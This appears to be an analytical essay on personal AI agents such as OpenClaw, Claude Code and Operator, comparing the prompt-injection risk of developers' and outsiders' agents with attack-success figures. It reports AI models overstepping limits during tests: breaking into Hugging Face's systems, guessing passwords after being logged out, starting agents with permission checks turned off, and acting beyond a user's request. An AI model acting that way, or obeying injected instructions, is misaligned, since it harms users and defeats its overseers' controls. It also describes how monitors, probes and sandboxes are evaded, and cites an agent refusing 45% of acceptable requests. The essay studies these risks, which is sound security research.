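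Malicious software is common in app stores, but it is more dangerous when an agent runs it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw skills ran with the agent's own authority. So whoever wrote a skill could act through any account the agent was logged in to.

The number of users harmed by these problems is unknown. VPNCentral reports thousands of downloads of the malicious skills, but researchers may have made some of them. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that OpenClaw caused the breaches. Security companies also benefit from alarming numbers because they sell protection.

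Steinberger made a similar complaint about people who report flaws. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, and that the maintainers had rejected 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the invalid reports listed the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it is designed to run them. But the maintainers published 535 of the reports, nearly five a day, and Steinberger acknowledged real bugs, including ways to escape the sandbox and mistakes in how the agent asked for approval.

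Steinberger was particularly annoyed by *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and got them to fail badly. He objected that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and given the agents broad access without a sandbox. OpenClaw, he wrote, is for one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can give that agent instructions shares its access. His objection to the experiment is fair, but it applies less to malicious web pages and emails, which can reach an agent even if it has only one user. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents "insecure by default" because a single loop combines untrusted text, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer. Steinberger more or less agreed in his post, writing that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default.

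### Warnings, and a restraint that failed

Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* (2026) reports that China's national cybersecurity authorities and its IT ministry issued official warnings about OpenClaw's risks. People in China had adopted OpenClaw especially quickly. Belgium's cybersecurity centre also warned about its vulnerabilities and how much access to a computer it needed.

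In the 30 March interview, AFP asked Steinberger whether he worried about misuse. He said he did, a bit, and had deliberately not made OpenClaw easier to install. He wanted people to stop and read first, so they would know that AI makes mistakes and understand what prompt injection is. But a "cottage industry" of companies was now making installation simpler.

Steinberger was in much the same position as a developer that withholds an agent feature, because he withheld easy installation and other outsiders supplied it. Some charged for home visits, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered a hosted version called Kimi Claw that needed no installation. Five months after the interview, Steinberger gave up this restraint with OpenClaw 2.0, which was released on 31 August and was meant to work as soon as the user had installed it. It also protected passwords better and blocked setups that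 would put an agent on the internet without a login. His restraint had still achieved something, because while the software was at its most dangerous, people without technical skills had to find help or go without it.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI hired Steinberger less than three months after he started the project, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported on 15 February in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also approached him. Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, and he wanted access to the newest models. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he said he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use, and that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". OpenClaw went to an independent foundation. OpenAI donates to the foundation and pays for some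 of its use of AI models, and Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improving both companies' products.

Steinberger's employer, OpenAI, made the project more secure by providing a tool that searches code for security flaws, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also helped. But the project itself had few staff for much of this time. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers struggling to keep up, and Steinberger wrote that he used to handle releases alone. The worry that outsiders have less money for safety was accurate for OpenClaw's first months, but less so once it was famous enough to interest large companies.

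Anthropic's response was mostly about money. Claude subscriptions have a flat monthly price, and subscribers were leaving OpenClaw running on them day and night. 凤凰网 reports that early in 2026 Anthropic changed its servers so that several outside tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions, and that it amended its terms to match in mid-February. From 4 April, subscribers who wanted to use OpenClaw with Claude had to pay for that use separately. The Next Web (2026) said costs could rise by up to 50 times for some users, and reported that Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. The Decoder explains that flat prices do not suit agents that run continuously, and reports that Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

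In June, Anthropic tried a compromise by announcing a separate monthly allowance for agents, starting at $20. It withdrew the plan about two hours later and said it would reconsider how subscribers could use agents. By the end of August, OpenClaw 2.0 could connect to existing Claude subscriptions as well as ChatGPT ones, so Anthropic had apparently eased the restriction.

Anthropic had never tried to ban OpenClaw from using Claude, which remained available through the API at full price. Still, a developer can make an always-on agent far more expensive to run even if it has no control over the outsider's code. Anthropic said it raised the cost because of strain on its infrastructure, but a developer worried about safety could do the same. But users can get around this by switching to another company's model, and OpenAI, which now employed OpenClaw's creator, was an obvious choice.

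Developers also gave their own agents more of OpenClaw's abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) reports that on 23 March, Anthropic let Claude control subscribers' Macs. Subscribers could send a task from their phones for Claude to carry out at home. Claude asked for permission before using each new application, and Anthropic advised people to keep it away from sensitive data. On 16 April, OpenAI enabled Codex to operate a computer in the background and retain memory between sessions.

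Anthropic had been selling computer control to outsiders since October 2024, so OpenClaw probably did not cause these releases. For the same reason, SiliconANGLE's guess that Claude's new feature ran on OpenClaw is probably wrong. OpenClaw may still have influenced when the companies released these products and how they packaged them. There is better evidence that it affected Jo, a smaller start-up with a similar product. Jo's marketing chief told The Information that after OpenClaw launched, the company decided it had to bring its own launch forward.

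Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September, and users soon noticed that its personality and memory files had the same names as OpenClaw's and some nearly identical sentences. 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* reports that Nat Friedman, who leads product work at Meta's AI lab, replied that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had strongly inspired it. He had bought several hundred Mac minis for his staff after trying OpenClaw in January. He said Meta wanted to make something like OpenClaw that was safe, easy to use and able to reach billions of people. Muse runs on a private virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so ordinary users do not have to secure their own machines.

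### Would it have happened anyway?

Steinberger told AFP that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies", because they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong". His explanation closely matches the view that when careful developers hold back, less careful ones build the product instead. The large companies had most of the parts but held back, and Steinberger released a product that exposed tens of thousands of computers. When Anthropic and Meta later released comparable agents, they included precautions that early OpenClaw users had to set up themselves.

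But Steinberger was describing his own achievement, and "couldn't" is too strong. Anthropic had released its desktop agent a week before the interview. The companies were slower than he was, but he was quick partly because he already had their tools, Codex and Claude. His story also doesn't show what would have happened if a developer had released a careful personal agent in 2025. Some people who installed OpenClaw would surely have chosen that agent instead. Others wanted to pick their own model, keep their data at home and give the agent full access, and a careful agent from OpenAI would not have offered all of this.

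The displacement share can't be reliably estimated from these figures, because OpenClaw's decline in April had several possible causes. First-party agents may have drawn users away, since Claude had just gained desktop control and Codex gained it that month. Anthropic also raised the cost of running OpenClaw in April. Some users left for Hermes, another outsider's agent, which by late August was gaining stars at more than ten times OpenClaw's rate. Others had probably just lost interest.

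The best support for the opposing view, that a developer's release matters more, comes from the organisations that did not use OpenClaw. In September, Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, on the foundation's own blog, that almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, the deployment of agents that run continuously "remains limited". He added that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Two months earlier, the foundation had celebrated millions of new agents a week. Both statements could be true, because trying an agent at home is very different from letting it into a company's systems, and many people who try one soon turn it off. But Lin's statement suggests that even an extraordinarily popular release by an outsider did not make this kind of agent normal at work.

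Lin had a reason to stress the problem, since he was announcing a solution. OpenClaw Enterprise is free software that lets an organisation run many agents under shared rules. It separates trusted from untrusted work, confines agents to sandboxes, has a language model review what they do, and gives each agent specific permissions. It was still unfinished in September, and Lin recommended it only for internal trials.

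OpenAI had started OpenClaw Enterprise and then donated it to the foundation, which developed it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. An outsider had made the agent, but OpenAI, a company that trains models, did much of the work of making it acceptable to employers. OpenAI was also one of the two companies Lin named as trying it out. Its staff already had an OpenClaw agent that could read their code, find the cause of a reported bug and publish a fix.

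## Are outsiders' agents less careful?

OpenClaw's exposed installations and malicious add-ons are consistent with the view that when developers hold back agent features, careless outsiders build them instead. But that view holds only if outsiders' agents in general, not just OpenClaw, are riskier per user than the developer's own would be, and by a wide enough margin.

How much riskier third-party agents must be for a first-party release to reduce harm depends on the displacement share, the fraction of first-party users who would otherwise have used a third-party agent. Suppose a third-party agent is ten times as risky per user as the first-party one, and 100 people use the first-party agent. Their total risk equals that of ten people using the third-party agent, so the release reduces harm only if more than ten of the 100 would otherwise have used the third-party agent. In general, if third-party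 agents are *k* times as risky, the displacement share has to be above 1/*k*. If they are only one and a half times as risky, it has to be above two thirds.

Nobody seems to have measured *k* directly. It depends on how often agents run into attacks, how often the attacks succeed, and how much damage an agent can do with the accounts and files it can reach. Most of the 2026 evidence is about how often attacks succeed, and some of it comes from running the same model in first-party and third-party agents.

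### Who controls each layer of protection

The comment that an attacker planted on a website instructs an agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's email. Several layers of protection could stop this attack. The model may have learned in training to ignore instructions in web pages. A monitor may flag the comment before the model acts on it, or block the message that would send the code away. The agent may ask the user for confirmation, or the site may be on a blocklist. If the sandbox keeps the agent out of the inbox, the agent can't fetch the code.

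| Layer | Who controls it in a first-party agent | Who controls it in a third-party agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Developer | Developer |
| Written instructions | Developer | Outsider |
| Monitors that check web pages, screens or planned actions | Developer | Outsider |
| Monitors that read the model's internal state | Developer | Usually nobody, unless the model is open-weight |
| Confirmations | Developer | Developer (trained habit) and outsider (software) |
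| Blocked sites | Developer | Outsider |
| Sandbox | Developer, sometimes the user | Outsider, often the user |

Training is the only layer of protection that goes with the model into every scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test with 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance. With no other safeguards, the model refused 85.7% of them. An outsider who builds on this model gets roughly that protection without adding any safeguards. But an outsider can also cancel out a trained habit. If the model stops to ask whether to confirm a booking, the outsider can write the scaffold to answer "yes" every time.

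Outsiders' agents also benefit only from the training of models that developers sell. When OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3 in May 2025, it left the API version on GPT-4o, so outsiders didn't get the new model's improvements. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and in all financial transactions tested. Its susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%. The biggest change was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a standard set of them, the share of safe answers rose from 37% to 97%.

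Even with the better model, one injection in five worked. OpenAI described Operator's screen monitor, which was part of the product, as its main defence against injection.

### Anthropic's tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, has the most detailed measurements of the product's layers. Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, to find new prompt injections for browser agents. It then tried the attacks ten times in each of 129 web environments that it had kept out of the models' training. It counted only the injections that the model saw, and a program checked whether each one had worked.

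When Opus 4.8 could reason before acting, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attack worked in 81 of the 129 environments without safeguards and in five with them. The safeguards include probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. They inspect whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. A later and stronger setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

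The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in this system card and two later ones (Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1). All the models could reason first. The July and September browser tests used auto mode as the safeguard.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, May | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
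| Browser, May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser, July | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browser, July | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Computer use, May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Coding, May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, September (stronger attacker) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* points out that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and that API customers get the model without those products' safeguards. An outsider who added no safeguards would therefore have a hijack rate of about 31.5%. That makes *k* about 63, so a displacement share of only 2% would be enough to justify a release.

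This favors the developer far too much, because it compares a bare model with a finished product. A competent outsider would add some protection. Anthropic says that the bare configuration does not exist in Cowork, which always runs the probes, and that it switched them off only for the test.

The red-teamers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on Opus 4.8. Someone who could practise on the finished product might do better. In the May coding test, an automated attacker with 200 attempts at each goal reached 57.5% of its goals without safeguards and 37.5% with them. In the computer-use test, which had only 14 cases, the safeguards made no significant difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

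The ratio is also a poor guide to other models. With safeguards, Sonnet 4.6 was still easier to hijack in a browser than Mythos Preview was without them (23.6% against 5.9%). On the same 129 environments, the rate without safeguards fell to 3.70% with Opus 5, so an outsider who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have gained most of the protection that the product layers had provided two months earlier. Not every new model brings this improvement, since Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8.

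*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that safeguards make up for a model being less robust, because they are a patch applied at deployment. This may not matter much to users of Anthropic's browser products if the safeguards work, but it matters more to outsiders, who get the model without them.

Safeguards against misuse can also make an agent easier to hijack, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology can pass a suspicious request to an older model. In the September browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after such a handover, nearly always to Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came after one.

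### The same model in different agents

A better way to estimate *k* is to put the same model in a first-party and a third-party agent and attack both. The scaffold seems to affect resistance to attacks far more than it affects ability, where Koc and colleagues traced only 0.36% of the variation in scores to it. *Harness Matters* (2026) tested six scaffolds for web agents with seven models and found that both the scaffold and the model strongly affected resistance to attacks. Some scaffolds that completed fewer tasks had stricter checks and behaved unsafely less often.

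*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports the largest difference in favour of a developer. One of its attacks puts malicious instructions in a file that the agent rereads in later sessions and treats as standing guidance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of 30 cases in OpenClaw and 13.3% in Claude Code. That gives a *k* of about 6.5, so a release would be worthwhile at a displacement share above 15%.

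But Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of the users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 83.3% for OpenClaw, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer chances. If the attack success rate had fallen only in proportion to the completed tasks, about 38% of attacks would still have succeeded, so Claude Code was probably safer for other reasons too. Users may not value the added safety if the agent keeps failing at their tasks, and some would presumably go back to OpenClaw, which would lower the displacement share.

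*AgentHazard* (2026) found a smaller gap with a model that Anthropic had not trained, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model behaved harmfully in 43.0% of cases in Claude Code and 64.1% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's rate was slightly lower in the first round of interaction (29.9% against 33.5%) but much higher by the second (62.4% against 42.9%). The overall rates give a *k* of about 1.5, so the release would reduce this kind of harm only if more than about two thirds of the first-party agent's users came from the third-party agent.

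Sometimes the outsider's agent is the safer one. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested what coding agents do when a project's setup instructions lead them to install software from an untrustworthy source. It ran Claude Sonnet in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, an agent made by GitHub. Claude Code was better at detecting the problem in one version of the attack, but in another, Copilot CLI detected it in all 10 runs and Claude Code in none.

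Claude Code pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act if something looks suspicious, while Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports it. But GitHub's written instructions for Copilot CLI emphasize security more, and they led the model to flag an unfamiliar web address. Either company could copy the other's protection.

Moonshot built Kimi Claw on OpenClaw's code, so the first-party agent is a modified version of the third-party one. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested both on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model and found clearly different risks. It attributes such differences to an agent's tools, how it stores information and how its software controls the model while it runs.

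There is no reason to expect *k* to be the same for all agents. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was the safest model it tested in the Nanobot scaffold, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tried 328 attacks that worked through things an agent keeps between sessions, such as its memory. It tested seven popular scaffolds and found no combination of model and scaffold that did well against every type of attack.

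An outsider can also choose a more robust model than a rival developer uses in its own agent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has a benchmark of injections from public competitions. Anthropic's September card reports that 15 attempts were enough to hijack Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the leading models from other companies, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. A third-party agent built on Claude could therefore be harder to hijack than another developer's first-party agent, although that developer's product may have protections that the test left out.

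### Failures in developers' own agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that security researchers soon manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. Two months after the launch, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. The company had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses, and this attacker found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI hoped to fix problems before real attackers exploited them. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* similarly calls injection "far from a solved problem".

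Atlas was also easy to misuse. OpenAI had presented its earlier browser agent as one that would refuse harmful tasks, but when hCaptcha gave Atlas 19 abusive tasks, such as getting around limits on repeated requests, it completed 16. The browser agents that hCaptcha tested rarely refused, and their refusals were easy to overcome by rephrasing the request. hCaptcha sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in such results.

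Coding agents have had similar problems. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) showed that an attacker could get Claude Code to run untrusted code without asking the user, who had only requested a summary. According to infosecge's *Comment and Control*, Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that one family of injections worked on GitHub's coding agent and also on those that two AI developers, Anthropic and Google, had built themselves.

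An agent can also do things its user doesn't expect without any attacker being involved. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Code why a scrollbar had appeared on a page he was designing. He left and came back to see it opening Firefox and then Safari to investigate. He had not told it to use a browser and had not thought it could control one that way. No harm came of it, but the example shows that users may learn little from a list of approved tools about what a capable model can do once it can run commands.

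Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now decides on many actions that used to require the user's approval. It is hard to say whether this is more or less careful. People who see dozens of permission prompts may stop reading them, but a classifier doesn't have access to everything the user had in mind.

The most serious incidents happened during tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of the incidents behind its pause occurred in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised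 actions. The model continued to treat the test as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

These were the developers' own agents, so we can't use the incidents to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's products with outsiders'. But the incidents make it harder to assume that a developer will contain its own agents. Both companies traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for reaching a goal by means its developer did not intend. If training is the cause, agents that outsiders build on these models may have the same tendency, and a good sandbox is the layer most likely to limit the damage.

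The companies responded with more monitoring. OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. By monitoring internal use, the company had already caught an early version of Opus 5 guessing common passwords after a service accidentally logged the model out. It had also caught Mythos 5.1, in rare cases, starting other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic saw such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, so a small firm using a third-party agent would probably have missed them.

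### Protections that outsiders have added

Most of the product's layers are ordinary software that outsiders have shown they can build. Shan and Xin (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, found that OpenClaw relied mainly on the model for its security and, on average, resisted only 17% of attempts to escape the sandbox. They then added a layer that asked a human to approve risky actions. This layer stopped up to eight severe attacks that had got past OpenClaw's own defences.

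*SafeHarness* (2026) built protections into several stages of an agent's work. With the model DeepSeek-Chat, this reduced the share of unsafe runs by 18.7 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the scaffold. More than half of the runs were unsafe without the protections, so many were still unsafe with them.

Outsiders can also use protections that large companies publish. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines an injection detector with a check on whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted, cut successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. It did so without access to a closed model's internals. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, which controls where information from untrusted sources can flow within an agent. FIDES applies fixed rules, so its protection against the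 attacks it covers does not depend on the model recognising a trick.

The probes are harder to copy. An API customer sees only the text that a model produces, and can't train a detector on the model's internal representations. But Anthropic could sell the probes along with the model, which would reduce the risk from third-party agents without Anthropic releasing an agent of its own.

### Who publishes safety tests

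These examples show what outsiders can do, but they are weaker evidence of what outsiders usually do. The best survey is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere examined 30 prominent agents available by December 2025. Its *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these, all from companies that train models: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

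So when an outsider builds a highly autonomous agent, customers will probably find no published test of it. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) notes that many such agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A test of one of those models doesn't cover the outsider's own software, and the comparisons above suggest that this software can change the result a great deal.

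Some of the companies behind the other nine agents may have tested them for safety without publishing the results. Large developers also have more staff to write safety documents and get more attention from the press and regulators. The lack of published safety information also predates the current agents. The Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* reports that, in an earlier edition of the Index, 19.4% of agent developers published information about their safety policies and fewer than 10% about safety evaluations.

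Developers' disclosures are uneven too. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published by spring 2026. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, which measured resistance to known attacks through connected services. It was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. Google described stronger resistance in Gemini 3 without giving a number, and Meta had tested its guardrails but not a finished agent. Only Anthropic gave separate results for browsers, coding, computer use and other tools. So for recent models, most of the published evidence that a developer's product is safer than its bare model comes from Anthropic, which ran many of the tests itself.

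## Why did developers say they released agents, and what did they learn?

OpenAI and Anthropic both knew about prompt injection before they sold their first agents, and neither had solved it. They gave several reasons for releasing the agents anyway, but they rarely argued that outsiders would build the same thing regardless, as other people sometimes argue on their behalf. Both companies put more weight on what they would learn from use, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of those expectations.

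### Anthropic's case for starting early

Anthropic released computer use, which lets Claude operate a mouse and keyboard, as a public beta in October 2024. It did so partly because so much work happens on computers that a model able to use ordinary software could help with many tasks, without anyone having to build a special tool for each one.

Anthropic also made a safety argument based on its AI Safety Levels. It assigns each model a level, and higher levels require stronger protections. At the time, all its models were at Level 2, the baseline. Level 3 is for models that might seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

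Anthropic reasoned that computer use mainly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, so the harms to worry about in a Level 2 model were present-day ones, such as prompt injection and election spam. In a later model with dangerous knowledge, computer use might make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic thought it was probably better to start dealing with the problems in the weaker model than to add computer use for the first time to a more dangerous one.

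Anthropic was comparing two dates for its own release, so this argument would be the same even if outsiders could not build agents.

The argument has considerable merit. A model that completes 14.9% of OSWorld tasks usually gets stuck before it can do much damage, and some of Claude's early mistakes were funny. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it abandoned a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

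But Anthropic could also have kept testing computer use with its own staff and hired attackers until it knew how to stop prompt injection. Anthropic didn't explain in the post why it couldn't learn this without customers. It had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, so much of Claude's early contact with the live web presumably happened on customers' machines.

The argument also depends on lessons from a weak model carrying over to a strong one. Some probably do, since scanning web pages for hidden instructions and asking before sending an email can protect any model. But studying a model that gives up after a few failed clicks teaches a developer little about one that opens a second browser on its own initiative to get a job done, as Claude later did on Willison's computer.

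### Seven months later

Anthropic's condition, that its models needed only Level 2 protections, held for about seven months. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections as a precaution, though it had not determined whether the model needed them.

By then, developers had learned a little about making agents safe. Willison wrote in January 2025 that Claude's computer use had fallen for a prompt injection "at the first hurdle". In February, Anthropic announced its next model in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* and said it was now testing for these attacks and training Claude to resist them. OpenAI had built a monitor and measured how well it worked. Both companies could measure the problem and reduce it, but the version of Operator that OpenAI released in May still fell for one in five injections in the company's tests.

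The agents were also too unreliable for people to depend on. Lee (2025), in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, tried several in June 2025 and found Operator the best of them, though he added that this was not saying much. Developers can learn from an agent at little risk when nobody trusts it with anything important, but they then learn little about what happens when people do trust one.

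The biggest improvement in the model itself came much later. Opus 5, released in July 2026, was the first Claude model to resist nearly all prompt injections in Anthropic's browser tests without other safeguards. It came out 21 months after the computer-use beta and 14 months after Opus 4. Anthropic developed those tests with professional attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from experience with the public.

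Level 3 is also an odd measure of whether an agent is safe to release, because the protections that came with it are narrow. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs for weapons-related content, a bug bounty rewards people who find ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls guard against theft of the model. Anthropic said the deployment measures were meant to address only issues related to such weapons. A user whose agent is hijacked by a malicious web page is no better off with a Level 3 model than with a Level 2 one.

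For everyday harms like this, the stakes depend mostly on how many people use agents and which accounts they connect. A better version of Anthropic's argument is therefore that developers should release agents while few people rely on them. On this version, the potential harm from mistakes rose gradually as more people gave agents access to their email, with no sudden change in May 2025.

For catastrophic harms, the safety level is closer to the right measure, and OpenAI's experience shows how quickly it could change. Before launching Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested whether the agent could help automate biological work. Operator succeeded in only 1% of attempts. It reached the upload page of a DNA supplier's website every time, but in ten attempts it never correctly copied a short piece of a virus's genome, because it misread long strings of letters on the screen. OpenAI rated the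 risk low. Six months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

If OpenAI had waited until July to release its first agent, that agent would have been at the higher level, which is what Anthropic had wanted to avoid. This supports an early start better than anything in Anthropic's post, but it is one case, and the two agents differed in more than their release dates. ChatGPT agent could read web pages as text and run commands, so it no longer had to copy everything from images of the screen.

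Anthropic gave similar reasons for adopting Level 3 early and for releasing computer use early. It wanted to develop, test and refine the Level 3 protections before it needed them. But practising with a safeguard is less risky than practising with an agent, because a premature safeguard wrongly refuses some customers' requests, whereas a premature agent could cause some customers to lose control of their email.

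### OpenAI's delay and its complaint about Anthropic

OpenAI took longer to release an agent, and some of its staff thought Anthropic had been careless. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024, updated January 2025) summarizes reports from Bloomberg and The Information. In November 2024, Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January. On 7 January, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had apparently delayed it. Operator still came out in January, on the 23rd, so most of any delay must have come before November.

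Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* gives more of The Information's account. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy something online, and the agent ends up on a malicious site containing instructions to log in to the user's email and steal their credit card details. An OpenAI employee explained that an agent controlling a computer can do far more damage than a chatbot if an attacker takes it over.

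Anthropic acknowledged the danger of prompt injection and then advised programmers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. Its "laissez faire" attitude reportedly surprised some OpenAI employees. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. He said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" if it had done the same.

These are second-hand reports of opinions about a competitor. Besides giving advice, Anthropic had built classifiers to detect misuse and, with an American election approaching, had taken steps to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. But the criticism seems fair in one respect, because these measures were aimed at malicious users and Zaremba's colleagues were worried about websites attacking well-meaning ones. In Anthropic's defence, its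 beta was for programmers, who could reasonably be expected to set up a separate machine, while OpenAI was preparing a product for ordinary subscribers.

Zaremba's remark suggests that fame can make a company more careful. If OpenAI expected more public anger than Anthropic for the same release, it had more reason to wait. A hobbyist such as Steinberger, with no brand to protect, had less reason to wait than either company.

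OpenAI learned a lot about the model before releasing it. Its staff first tested the model without safeguards, ready to step in before it did real harm. Outside testers from twenty countries then looked for ways around the protections OpenAI had added. In the trial of 100 typical tasks, the model made 13 mistakes, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as setting a medicine reminder for the wrong date. Asking the user for confirmation cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The monitor for prompt injections raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, so it was not too annoying to leave on. OpenAI also made the model very cautious at first. In one standard test, it refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

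OpenAI described a limit to what a developer can learn from private tests. It had told the outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and they sometimes had to build mock websites and email accounts to demonstrate an attack, so their findings might have missed the worst risks. OpenAI gave this as a reason to start with a small group of users it could monitor closely. This argument for releasing in steps is more specific than Anthropic's because it identifies a gap in testing.

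OpenAI's greater caution did not last long. In March, seven weeks after launching Operator, it opened Operator's model to API customers. It warned that a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a customer's own computer than in Operator's browser, and that the API could allow spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI was now selling a product rather like the one its employees had criticised, with similar advice about isolating it, although it did include its checks for prompt injection.

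### What OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to learn from customers

OpenAI wrote less about danger in Operator's launch post than in its safety document. The post said Operator would save people time on everyday tasks and help businesses that wanted "higher rates of conversion", meaning more visitors who buy something. OpenAI was working with companies including Instacart, Uber and OpenTable, and with the City of Stockton, which wanted to make it easier for residents to enrol in public services. The limited preview would let OpenAI learn from users and improve the agent before offering it more widely.

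A month later, Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview. The company said it wanted to learn how programmers used Claude for coding so that it could improve future models. Its own engineers already found the tool indispensable, and in early tests Claude Code had finished some tasks in one go that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic did not offer a safety argument for the release.

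The argument that outsiders would do it anyway would have been most obviously true of Claude Code. In the announcement of Claude Code, Anthropic also quoted praise for its new model from Cursor, Cognition, Vercel and Replit, all of which were already using Claude in programming tools or agents. Anthropic quoted them to show how good the model was, and didn't suggest that Claude Code would be any safer than what these customers were building.

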